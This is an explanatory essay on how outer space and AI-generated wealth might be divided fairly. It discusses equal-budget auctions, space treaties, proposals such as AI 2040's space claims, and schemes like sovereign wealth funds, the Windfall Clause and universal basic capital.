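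Dworkin saw that passing the envy test was not enough to make a division fair. Suppose the auctioneer could trade the whole island for plovers' eggs and old claret, and gave everyone identical amounts. Nobody would envy anyone else's share, but a survivor who hated eggs and claret could fairly complain. Bidding makes this kind of unfairness less likely because the survivors' own tastes determine what the lots are and what they cost.

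The prices also measure how much other people want what each person takes. Ana ends up with less than one galaxy and Cleo with five, because Ben competes with Ana for the only nearby one. Ana might think this unfair, since she did not choose to love a popular place. But she would refuse to swap with Cleo, so it is hard to say what she has been denied. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes from Pomona College, remarks that defending markets in the name of equality is novel, since most people think of markets as a source of inequality. The notes also point out that the auction can clear at more than one set of prices, and someone may do better under one set than another. Both outcomes pass the envy test, so the test cannot settle which is fairer.

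### Galaxies that must stay whole

Equal budgets can fail completely when an item has to go to one owner. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) gives the simplest case, in which two people with equal budgets want the same item. Both will try to buy it at any price within their budgets, and neither can buy it at a higher price, so no price leaves exactly one buyer.

For problems of this kind, such as assigning university courses, *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish 2011) proposes making the budgets very slightly unequal, and proves that prices then exist at which demand approximately matches supply. If the nearby galaxy couldn't be split and a lottery gave Ana 101 tokens, she would buy all of it for 101, and Ben and Cleo would get 4.5 distant galaxies each. If Ben won the extra token instead, he would get the nearby galaxy and Ana would get 4.5 distant ones, although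 she values the nearby one at 20. Budish's method guarantees that any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the envied bundle. This guarantee is useful to a student with five courses, but it doesn't help Ana, because the nearby galaxy is all Ben has.

A lottery for the galaxy itself would give people equal chances but unequal results. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025) reports that no existing method of handing out bundles of indivisible goods achieves the desired fairness and efficiency both before and after the draw.

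Budish's approximate solution can also be hard to compute. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* that finding it belongs to a class of problems for which no known method is always fast. Real cases have been easier. In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) solved the largest course-allocation problems they had in under an hour on a laptop, where earlier software needed a day on a fleet of servers. Their method left no course overfull. Two of the team are founding directors of the company that sells the system, though universities do use it.

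For most of space, it is better to make the lots smaller. There are so many reachable stars per person that auctioning them one by one would be almost the same as auctioning perfectly divisible goods. Indivisibility would be a problem only if people insisted on having a whole galaxy, perhaps to keep it under one set of laws. In such cases, Mazor suggests dividing rights instead of objects, as heirs do when they share the use of a holiday home.

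### Bidders who do not know what they are buying

The auction gives people what they think they want. According to Pomona College class notes, two students objected that it requires unrealistic amounts of information, since few people know all their ambitions at any one time. Even students choosing courses report their preferences imperfectly. They may have to rate each course as "favorite", "great", "good" or "fair", which a hand-tuned formula turns into numbers. Bidders for galaxies would know far less about their options than students know about courses, and might not learn more for billions of years.

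Equal budgets give everyone the safe choice of buying an equal fraction of everything. This is always affordable because the prices of all the goods add up to the total number of tokens. In the example, a third of the nearby galaxy costs 40 tokens and three distant ones cost 60. An organiser could give this bundle to anyone who did not want to bid. This would protect people who know that they cannot judge the goods, but not people who misjudge them with confidence.

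People born after the auction cannot bid. Mazor replies that executors face a smaller version of this problem when some heirs are infants or not yet born, and make educated guesses about what those heirs will want. But an executor knows roughly how many grandchildren to expect, while the number of people who will have a claim to space is uncertain. A reader's comment on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* warns that people could clone themselves to collect more shares. If Ana made a copy of herself before the organiser issued the tokens, she and her copy would together receive 200 and could buy the whole nearby galaxy. The critic answers that the law could count all the clones of one person as a single claimant, though this would be hard on a clone who had become a different person.

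### Harmful neighbours

The proof of efficiency assumes that people care only about their own bundles. Suppose Ben plans to do something with his galaxies that horrifies Cleo, and she would give up one of hers to stop him. If Ben would accept, the deal would benefit them both, so the auction's result was not efficient. Cleo had no way to bid for his restraint. Ben's plan might also harm minds that he creates, and they would have no tokens to bid with.

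Velez's *Fairness and externalities* extends the envy test to people who care about what others have. Ana does not envy Ben if she likes the current allocation at least as much as one in which they swap bundles and everyone else keeps theirs. Velez proves that allocations without envy exist for many such tastes, including a dislike of inequality, but they are efficient only under further conditions.

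Letting victims sue afterwards may not work in space. Forethought points out that nearby galaxies might take millions of years even to learn that an aggressor had conquered one of their neighbours. Any limits would therefore have to be part of what the auction sells. Mazor's approach allows this, because an organiser can sell the right to a galaxy's energy without the right to build weapons with it.

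### Lies, collusion and outside money

Bidders can sometimes gain by misreporting their tastes. If Ben pretended that the nearby galaxy was worth 7.5 distant ones to him, its price would rise to about 136 tokens and the price of a distant galaxy would fall to about 18. He would get four-fifteenths of the nearby galaxy and 3.5 distant ones. By his true taste, that share is worth 5.1 distant galaxies, compared with 5 if he were honest.

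Among eight billion bidders, one person's lie would barely move the prices, so that person would gain almost nothing from it. But Budish and colleagues explain that this is formally guaranteed only if there are far more bidders than possible ways of ranking the bundles. Four galaxies make 16 bundles, counting the empty one, and there are about 21 trillion ways to rank them. The team therefore had a program search for profitable lies in real data from three schools. At two schools it found few or none, but at the third it found a simple one that the researchers had failed to predict in over a year of work. They changed the rules so that students had less to gain from pretending to dislike courses nobody else wanted, and the program then found much less to exploit.

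Groups are more dangerous than individuals. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020) notes that no group could do better by dividing its own members' share of the resources among themselves, so an honest group has no reason to break away. But a group can gain by staying and bidding dishonestly. Suppose Ben secretly agrees with Ana to bid only for distant galaxies. Ana gets the whole nearby galaxy for her 100 tokens, and Ben and Cleo get 4.5 distant ones each. Ana then gives Ben an eighth of the nearby galaxy. Her bundle is now worth 17.5 to her instead of 16.7, and his is worth 5.25 to him instead of 5, while Cleo has lost half a galaxy. The envy test would not reveal the fraud, because Cleo still doesn't want to swap with either of them. At the honest prices, though, Ana and Ben each hold 105 tokens' worth and Cleo only 90.

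Money from outside the auction does even more damage. If the organiser sold Ana 860 extra tokens for dollars, the nearby galaxy would cost 800 tokens and a distant one 40. Ana would take the nearby galaxy and four distant ones. Ben and Cleo would get 2.5 distant galaxies each. To them, these would be worth half as much as their original bundles and less than a third of everything. To prevent this, the organiser would have to refuse to sell tokens and also restrict trade after the division, because otherwise Ana could pay Ben to bid for her and hand over what he won.

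Even a ban on trade would not remove the unequal wealth that bidders own outside the auction. If Ana already owned the only rockets, Ben and Cleo would have to pay her part of their equal shares to reach their galaxies. Dworkin's survivors do not have this problem, because they arrive with nothing and everything on the island is in the auction.

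## Proposals for dividing space among people

Before an auction with equal budgets can begin, somebody must decide who may bid, what is for sale and whether buyers may resell it. Proposals for space differ on all of these points, and some would create no private owners.

| Rule | Who receives | What they receive | When | Can they sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever arrives first | Whatever they can hold | On arrival | Yes, if others recognise the title |
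| Shares for countries | Governments | A region, or a fraction of the total | When governments sign a treaty | Only if the treaty allows it |
| Common ownership | Everyone jointly | A right of use or a share of the rent | As people begin to use each resource | No |
| AI 2040 | People in general, with a tenth for altruists | Claims | Possibly in stages over thousands of years | Yes, perhaps after a waiting period |
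| Release by distance | People now, then later generations | One shell of space after another | As each round comes up | Left open |
| Stratified utopia | Groups with different values | Near resources for ordinary purposes, distant ones for the rest | At a general settlement | Left open |

### First come, first served

If people do not agree on another rule, space will go to whoever gets there first, which at present would favour Americans. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out. The first to build industry in space would also get the scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from mistakes. They could build with material already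 in space, which saves the cost of launching it from Earth.

A lead of this kind might grow by itself. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on who could end up controlling space, a reader summarises an argument that if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, someone who starts with more than half of all resources and does not trade ends up with an ever larger fraction. Suppose that one country has 60 units of capital and another has 40, and that each unit a country owns adds 0.1 percentage points to its yearly growth rate. The first country starts out growing at 6 per cent a year and the second at 4 per cent. After 10 years they have 150 and 67 units, and after 15 years 600 and 100, so the first country's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. If both had grown at the same constant rate, it would have stayed at 60. Trade weakens the effect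 because each side then benefits from the size of the other.

Low Earth orbit already works partly on this principle. In late November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, roughly 80 times the number now active. Common Dreams' *The Orbital Enclosure*, an opinion piece opposing the decision, reports that the regulator dismissed petitions from astronomers, environmental groups and rival operators. The licence lasts 15 years and confers no ownership, but one country's regulator still decided who could fill a region that every country uses.

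A second worry is that a free-for-all might select for bad values. Forethought warns that a race could favour "locust" settlers, who want only to acquire and consume.

That danger may be smaller than it sounds, because the rule favours whoever owns the rockets, regardless of their values. Settlers who want to fill galaxies with happy people can also travel at top speed, and start filling them once they have reached the last one.

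### What the treaties forbid and leave open

Governments settled part of the question in 1967. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. The ban has no distance limit, so it covers galaxies as well as the Moon. In *Why current space race could turn fatal*, the space-law scholar Cassandra Steer argues that the treaty, like a constitution, lays down lasting principles and that countries still have to work out the detailed rules.

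Article II mentions only "national" appropriation, which leaves a gap for private owners. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, suggests that private settlements may be easier to square with international law than public ones. Many lawyers reply that a private title is worth nothing unless a government recognises it, and that recognising it would itself be a form of national appropriation. The treaty also makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space. Salter reports that the White House proclaimed on 3 November 2026 that the solar system was open to use and permanent settlement by American citizens.

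Mining is a larger gap in the treaty. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own laws on it, and talks continue at the United Nations, but The Space Review reports no general agreement on how to interpret the treaty's principles. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison fails for stars, because a company that gathered all of a star's light and mined all of its planets would have everything of value there without claiming the star.

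The treaty also requires countries to use space for the benefit of all countries, but gives no formula for sharing that benefit. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by making the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" and barring anyone from owning resources still in the ground. Its members promise to set up an international system for mining once mining is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for poor countries and for those that contributed to exploration. But the agreement does not require equal shares, and the shares would go to states. It covers only the solar system. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

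Existing law therefore makes it hard for one government to hand out galaxies, since a government cannot give its citizens a title it is not allowed to hold. Governments could write a new treaty that created such titles, or a government could leave the 1967 treaty on a year's notice.

### Shares for countries, or for nobody in particular

Governments negotiate treaties, so a division among governments may be the easiest to reach. Parrack and Davidson discuss how an American lead in space could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even without a space race.

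If galaxies were divided among countries, the result for individuals would depend on the formula. If the 193 members of the United Nations took equal shares of 20 billion galaxies, each would get about 104 million. That is some 10,000 galaxies for each inhabitant of Tuvalu and one for every 14 Indians. Shares in proportion to economic output would give about 15 galaxies per American and half a galaxy per Indian. Shares in proportion to population would work out to 2.5 galaxies per person in every country, but a government could keep them all instead of distributing them.

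The most serious objection is that a dictator with a secure title to a tenth of the reachable universe could decide how vast numbers of people lived, even though they had no part in the bargain. The treaty could give everyone a right to leave, but that would be of little use to someone millions of light years from the nearest border.

Common ownership of space avoids giving today's governments permanent control. The British think tank Common Wealth argues in *Star Wars* (2025) that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty already provides the legal basis for common ownership, and that companies and rich countries are trying to undo this. A public body might license each use of space and pay everyone a share of the rent, rather than giving people galaxies to own. Henry George proposed a similar arrangement for land. People born later would automatically get a share, and nobody could sell theirs.

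Common ownership becomes harder to enforce with distance, and no central fund could collect rent from galaxies beyond the halfway point. It is most practical in the solar system and around nearby stars, where members could visit a mine or cut off anyone who stopped paying. Forethought has considered more modest controls, such as temporarily banning claims or requiring many countries to approve them.

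### The claims in AI 2040

The most developed plan for giving individuals claims to space is in *AI 2040*, an AI policy scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, in which a race to build superhuman AI ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen instead. It was released in the week after July 4, 2026, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog.

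In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. They make AI research public, let companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, and put off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about the scenario's supplement, the Space Governance Plan. The scenario recommends the deal without predicting that it will happen, and the supplement is listed under "Speculative Analysis".

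The supplement and the scenario's Epilogue propose distributing claims on space widely and letting people trade them, including for assets on Earth. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* puts each person's claim at an expected ten-billionth of everything in reach, which would be two galaxies if 20 billion are in reach.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* describes three further features that the planners considered:

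- People might have to wait before they could sell. The supplement calls even this somewhat paternalistic.
- Claims might come in instalments, with 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on.
- A tenth of resources might go to people who had behaved altruistically.

The planners want to settle the division early. Otherwise, if people expect to receive whatever they can bargain for, they will spend the years when AI is advancing fastest competing for a larger share, when they should be cooperating to make AI safe. A fixed equal claim removes the motive to compete, since competing can't make the claim larger. Letting people sell their claims freely partly restores that motive, because anyone who gets rich beforehand can buy other people's claims.

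The tenth reserved for altruists, 2 billion galaxies, has a similar weakness. If a million people qualified, each would receive 2,000, while everyone else would get 2.25 if the remaining 18 billion were divided equally among 8 billion people. A share almost 900 times the ordinary one would give people a strong incentive to appear altruistic. The critic expects them to game any test, and thinks this part of the plan is among the least likely to happen. Rewarding many more people would weaken the incentive, but would also make each reward smaller.

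The scenario forbids slavery and torture in the galaxies people own, and the supplement concedes that advanced AI might have to think hard about where the limits lie, including which experiences count as unpleasant. One commenter doubted that such rules were enough, because large parts of the universe would go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most deals people had tried, and that few communities would stay as dogmatic for thousands of years. A third pointed out that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful forever. That possibility is a problem for any plan that gives people wide freedom over what they own, and a right to leave would help only those who still wanted to leave.

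One of the scenario's authors replied that the Epilogue was meant to make the future concrete, and that in practice people should mostly hand such problems to AI systems, provided those systems were good enough at philosophy. The numbers are therefore best taken as illustrative. The plan also assumes that property rights will outlast superhuman AI, an assumption that *On Owning Galaxies* criticizes as a failure of imagination.

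### Releasing space a part at a time

Staged release lets people correct mistakes and leaves something for those who are not yet alive. Few galaxies would be lost at first. If each instalment in the AI 2040 version came ten times later than the one before, the eighth would come after 100 million years. By then, at Ord's rate of loss, the expansion of space would have carried less than 2 per cent of the galaxies out of reach. About a sixth would be out of reach by the ninth instalment, after a billion years, and most by the tenth, after 10 billion years. The organisers could avoid the loss by sending caretaker probes early and postponing only the decision about who owns what the probes find.

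The critic of AI 2040 would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of the same thickness to a later competition or civic process. This would leave nearly everything unallocated for now. The first region contains perhaps ten million stars, or one for every 800 people now alive. But the shells would be awkward units. There would be about 16.5 million of them within the reachable region, and a shell that starts at n thousand light years would have 3n² + 3n + 1 times the volume of the first region. Most shells between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, would contain almost nothing, so shells of equal mass would make more sense.

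Later rounds also create a problem, because people who did well in the first round could use their winnings to make themselves cleverer and then win the second. The critic accepts that the rules would have to adjust for this, and counts the chance to fix such faults between rounds as an advantage of having several. But people can fix them only while the early winners are not powerful enough to block the changes. Forethought suggests a different kind of delay, in which nobody leaves the solar system until people have thought carefully about the rules and understand better what technology will make possible.

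### Near resources for some, distant ones for others

Some people want the future to resemble a good version of the present, with families, gardens and the Earth intact. Others want to turn as much matter as possible into happy minds, or into forms of life nobody has yet imagined. In a "stratified utopia", the first group gets the resources near Earth and the second gets the distant ones.

Dividing space by distance could satisfy both groups far better than giving each half of everything. Suppose the first group cares only about the nearest thousandth of the space being divided, which lies within a tenth of the distance to the edge, and the second values every galaxy equally. If they split each region evenly, both get half of what they want. If they divide by distance, the first group gets everything it wants and the second gets 99.9 per cent. An auction with equal budgets would tend to produce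 a similar division without anyone having to sort people into groups.

The arrangement depends on people not minding what happens far away, but many do. To someone who thinks wild nature is full of suffering, a neighbour's utopia that recreates it has negative value, even in another galaxy. Groups that disagree in this way could still bargain over what each side must not do, as Ben and Cleo might have done over Ben's plans.

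Ordinary purposes may also need more space than the proposal assumes. If more energy means a longer life, someone with conventional tastes may want a thousand galaxies, and would lose heavily if placed in the group assumed not to want them. It would be safer to give everyone an equal claim first and let those who want only a garden trade the rest away.

### Who gets counted

Proposals for equal shares for "everyone" usually mean everyone alive on a particular day. This favours those people over their descendants, who may soon outnumber them. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would rise from 8 billion to about 170 trillion in a thousand years. An equal share would then fall from 2.5 galaxies per person to one galaxy for every 8,400 people. If the reachable region has 10²² stars, the middle of Ord's range, people would outnumber stars after about 2,800 years.

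Copying could be much quicker. If a person could exist as a computer program and every copy counted as a new claimant, someone who doubled their copies once a day would have more than 8 billion after 33 days and be entitled to about half of everything. Even people who disliked the idea would have to copy themselves to protect their shares. A reader of the critique notes that people could do something similar by having children very quickly and secretly shaping them to share their aims.

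A fixed register would stop this by giving a claim to everyone alive on a date that has already passed, and to nobody else. It is simple and hard to cheat, but people born later would depend on gifts and inheritance, a dependence that George said the living had no right to impose.

Under the critic's rule, all the clones of a person count as one claimant, so copying a digital mind no longer gains anything at other people's expense. If a share contains enough energy for a million years of thought, one mind can live for a million years or ten copies can live for 100,000 years each. But each of those ten copies would have a tenth of what other people have, even though it never asked to exist. The rule also needs a test for when two minds are the same person, and people would edit their copies just enough to fail it. The critic suggests that forcing children to serve the aims their parents shaped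 them for could violate the universal rights in the AI 2040 Epilogue, but such coercion would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary strict upbringing.

Another possibility is to require anyone who creates a new person, whether by having a child or by copying, to give that person at least a minimum amount from their own holding. Creating more people would then never increase a family's total, and no test of identity would be needed. The minimum could be generous. At 500 billion stars per galaxy, someone who owned 2.5 galaxies could give a star each to more than a trillion descendants. The rule would secure a decent start for everyone, but children of large families would still start with much less than only children.

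Reserving some of the space for people who come later would be more equal. Each new person could receive the same amount from the reserve, or it could be released in stages, with each stage divided among the people alive at the time. Either version would again give people an incentive to multiply, especially just before a count, unless the organisers also limited how many people anyone may create.

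For digital minds that are not copies of anybody, the first question is whether they have interests of their own. If they do not, giving them shares would only enrich whoever controls them. If they do, excluding them would be as arbitrary as excluding people born in a particular country. Even if they do have interests, the organisers would have to decide whether a company running one AI model as a million simultaneous copies has created one claimant or a million. Counting each copy would let the company manufacture claimants, while counting the model once could leave a million separate minds to live on a single share. The rule that creators must provide for those they create works best under this uncertainty, because the company would have to pay for every mind it started, and a mistake about the number would not take anything from anyone else.

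## Proposals for sharing AI income and capital

Claims on distant galaxies would pay nothing for a very long time, while people who lost their wages to machines would need money within months. Plans for the Earth therefore start with the companies that own AI now. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, put the main plans in order of how much control they would give ordinary people over the capital that earns the income. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which here includes robots that can do physical work.)

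| Scheme | Who owns the capital | How money reaches people | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Owners give some away | Owners change their minds |
| Universal basic income | Private owners | The state taxes owners and pays everyone cash | Politicians repeal it, or companies escape the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The fund pays dividends or finances services | Politicians spend the money on something else |
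| Universal basic capital | Citizens | Companies pay dividends to citizens | Citizens sell, or those in control pay no dividends |
| Capital with an off switch | Citizens | As above | Somebody takes the machines or the switches by force |

The ranking depends largely on how easily a company could avoid sharing its income by moving elsewhere. A state can tax only the companies that do business in its territory. If the state owns shares, it collects dividends wherever the company moves, and it can vote at shareholders' meetings. Citizens who own shares keep the dividends and votes without relying on the state. Trammell and Ho admit that the order is rough, because a democratic fund with a large block of votes might give citizens more say than millions of small individual holdings.

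### Gifts and promises from owners

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, makes a serious version of Scott Alexander's joke about free moons. He calculates that one person with 1,000 galaxies could provide about ten solar systems for everyone alive by giving away a thousandth of them. But he warns that rich people might behave differently in such a transformed world, and that some people want more than their neighbours have, however much that is. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on gifts.

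Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020, a company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an extreme level, measured as a share of world output. One per cent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has made. Signing now would have a low expected cost because the company would probably never have to pay, and the money could go to people in any country. But the clause would bind only companies that signed it, and a company rich enough to owe the money could afford a long fight in court.

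OpenAI once built a similar promise into its ownership structure. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further profits would go to a nonprofit. Just after OpenAI announced that it wanted to change this structure, Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* guessed that the original idea was to pay out most of the gains as a basic income. The company dropped the cap in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 per cent of the shares, the power to appoint the board, and a warrant for more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

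Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors put in a total of I and the company ends up worth V. If every investor's return were capped at 100 times their investment, the nonprofit would get V − 100I once V passed 100I. With 26 per cent of the shares, it gets 0.26V at any value. The two amounts are equal when V is about 135I, and below that the shares give the nonprofit more. At V = 1,000I, the cap would have given it 90 per cent of the company, compared with 26 per cent plus whatever the warrant brings. OpenAI therefore gave up most of the promise for the case where AI makes its owners extremely rich, which is also when everyone else would need it most.

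In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares, if stockholders approve, to a fund that might donate to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) reports that the company was planning to go public at a value of $1.5 to $2 trillion. At that value, the stake would be worth $75 to $100 billion. If the whole amount were shared equally in a single payment, each American would receive between $220 and $295, or each person in the world about $9 to $13.

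The board may add 2 percentage points to the stake for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. A tenfold rise could take the stake to 15 per cent in five steps if each threshold is 1.5 times the previous one, or to 41 per cent in 18 steps if each threshold is higher than the last by half of the baseline. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic will publish the thresholds later, and that about 20 per cent of its shares would serve public purposes, including those in the new fund. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund and its board decides on every addition, so nobody outside the company has a right to be paid.

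Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and the next day he promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America. He gave no details, according to the Associated Press' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company to 'every kid'* (2026). At nearly $150 a share, the gift to 72 million children would cost about $10.8 billion, which Mother Jones puts at less than 2 per cent of his wealth.

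Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, objects that donors can take back a gift, whereas workers can defend a concession they won through strikes and votes. He also gives the best counterexample, the social insurance that the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced in the 1880s to weaken the socialists, which lasted. But Bismarck ran a state that could force industrialists to pay, while only the AI companies can enforce their own promises.

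### Cash from the state

Under a universal basic income, the state taxes whoever owns the capital and pays everyone the same amount of cash. Musk favours a generous version that he calls "universal high income", although Saunders points out that Musk opposes even a 5 per cent tax on his own fortune. To stop people from impoverishing themselves, the state might forbid them to borrow against future payments, as American law already does for social security.

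Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarises a framework in which Anthropic links each policy to a level of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, the government would set up investment accounts and insure people against falls in their wages. At 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment benefits. It would move towards a basic income, with new taxes on consumption, capital gains and the use of AI, only if unemployment rose above historical peaks. The Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share the gains from AI, warns that unemployment is a late signal, because many people would stop looking for work or never start.

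The largest payment is in AI 2040, where a "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, according to *Introducing Plan A*. The planners peg it to computing power because they expect the prices of most other things to collapse. Governments cap total computing power and make companies buy permits, so much of the gain from AI goes to the state before it reaches shareholders. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while the scenario's economy roughly doubles each year. The dollar figures already allow for extreme deflation, so they should roughly indicate what the money would buy at today's prices. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that permit sales alone could finance such a large increase in welfare spending.

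The main worry about a basic income is that the state would have no lasting reason to pay it. Trammell and Ho set out the argument that workers won votes and welfare after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers and governments needed them and because they could strike, and that neither reason holds once machines do the work. However, every rich country now supports many people whose labour is not in demand, above all the elderly. This is evidence that transfers can last, but workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, while owners of robots would not expect to lose their robots.

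### A fund that owns for everyone

A sovereign wealth fund gives the public ownership of assets as well as a promise of payments. The best-known fund that pays citizens directly is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaskans set it up in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and it has paid residents a yearly dividend since the early 1980s. Every resident, including children, received $1,312 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, and the fund held over $89 billion.

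Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. For decades the legislature set the dividend by a formula. Then oil revenue collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, which cut each payment from about $2,000 to about $1,000. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that legislators must approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, and that governors may veto it. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5 per cent of the fund's value a year to pay for government as well as dividends. With the fund at $89 billion, that is more than $5,000 per resident, of which each received $1,000 in cash.

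The fund and the dividend both survived, but politicians could take most of the income when the budget was short. The pressure to do so would be greater after full automation, because governments would lose the taxes they now collect on wages. Norway avoids the conflict between cash and services by sending no cheques and using its fund's returns to support public spending.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for an American AI fund in June 2026. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* explains how it would work:

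1. Any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales would hand over half of its shares, once.
2. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public got half of those.
3. The fund would distribute 5 per cent of its market value each year, through direct payments and through spending on health care, education and housing.
4. Companies that moved abroad to escape would still owe the tax if their managers continued to run them from the United States or most of the shareholders stayed the same.

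Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the payments could start at more than $1,000 per person. The arithmetic is simple. If a fund owns a share s of AI capital worth K, pays out a fraction d each year and divides the money among N people, each person receives

s × K × d ÷ N.

If a $7 trillion fund owns half of the capital, K is $14 trillion. With d at 5 per cent, the fund pays out $350 billion a year. That is about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans, with nothing left over for health care, education or housing. It would be about $44 each if shared among 8 billion people.

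If a public fund owns half of all AI capital, earns 10 per cent a year and pays out half of that return, it grows by 5 per cent a year. If private owners reinvest their whole 10 per cent return, the public's share of AI capital falls from 50 per cent to 28 per cent after 20 years.

Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, since the yearly payments would still shrink. The tax would also apply to each new company once its sales reached the threshold, so people who invested in a promising start-up would expect to lose half of their stake. That could discourage them from investing or lead them to invest in another country.

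OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a smaller version in which six of the largest AI companies would each give the government 5 per cent of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these shares at about $800 billion. They object that the government would sell them over a decade and end up with no fund. If it sold a tenth of the shares each year while the price rose by 10 per cent a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion, or around $4,100 per American over the decade. If it kept the shares and paid out 5 per cent of their value each year, each American would get only about $120 in the first year, but the payments could continue and grow. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which has $2.2 trillion for a population less than 2 per cent of America's.

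A government could also buy shares, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. When *TIME* asked Trump about doing the same with OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Buying at the market price transfers no wealth from existing owners, so the public gains only if the shares later earn more than the government's borrowing costs.

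Whoever runs the fund would have great power over the companies. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from names that Congress supplied, and no party could hold more than four seats. Four is a majority, so one party could still control half of the votes in every large AI company. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* raises a related problem that already exists on a smaller scale. If the Pentagon owns stock in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price, it is unclear who should get the contract. The government would also be regulating the AI companies it owned shares in.

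*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% of respondents supported forcing AI companies to put half of their stock into a public fund. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

### Shares for each citizen

Universal basic capital puts assets in people's own names, without the commission. A plan from the People's Policy Project (2018), an American think tank, would do this only in part. The government would build up a fund of stocks, bonds and property and give every American one share. People couldn't sell their share, but they would receive a yearly dividend.

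Altman's American Equity Fund, from his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, would pay people partly in company shares. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value, in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land, in cash. The fund would divide both among all adult citizens. Altman estimated that each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. People could not sell or borrow against future payments, but they could use past payments as they liked. Mills's *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (2025) would have Congress pass a similar tax now but collect it only if an index of job losses rose far enough. Companies would avoid the tax if mass unemployment never came, but there would be a fight over who calculates the index.

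The United States has adopted only one national scheme of this kind, and it is much smaller. Under the Trump Accounts law of 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into a fund of American shares, and the child cannot normally withdraw it before turning 18. At a return of 7 per cent a year, it would grow to about $3,400 by then. But the equal grant does little for equality, because families who can afford it may add up to $5,000 a year. A child whose parents did so every year would have about $173,000, 51 times as much as a child whose parents added nothing.

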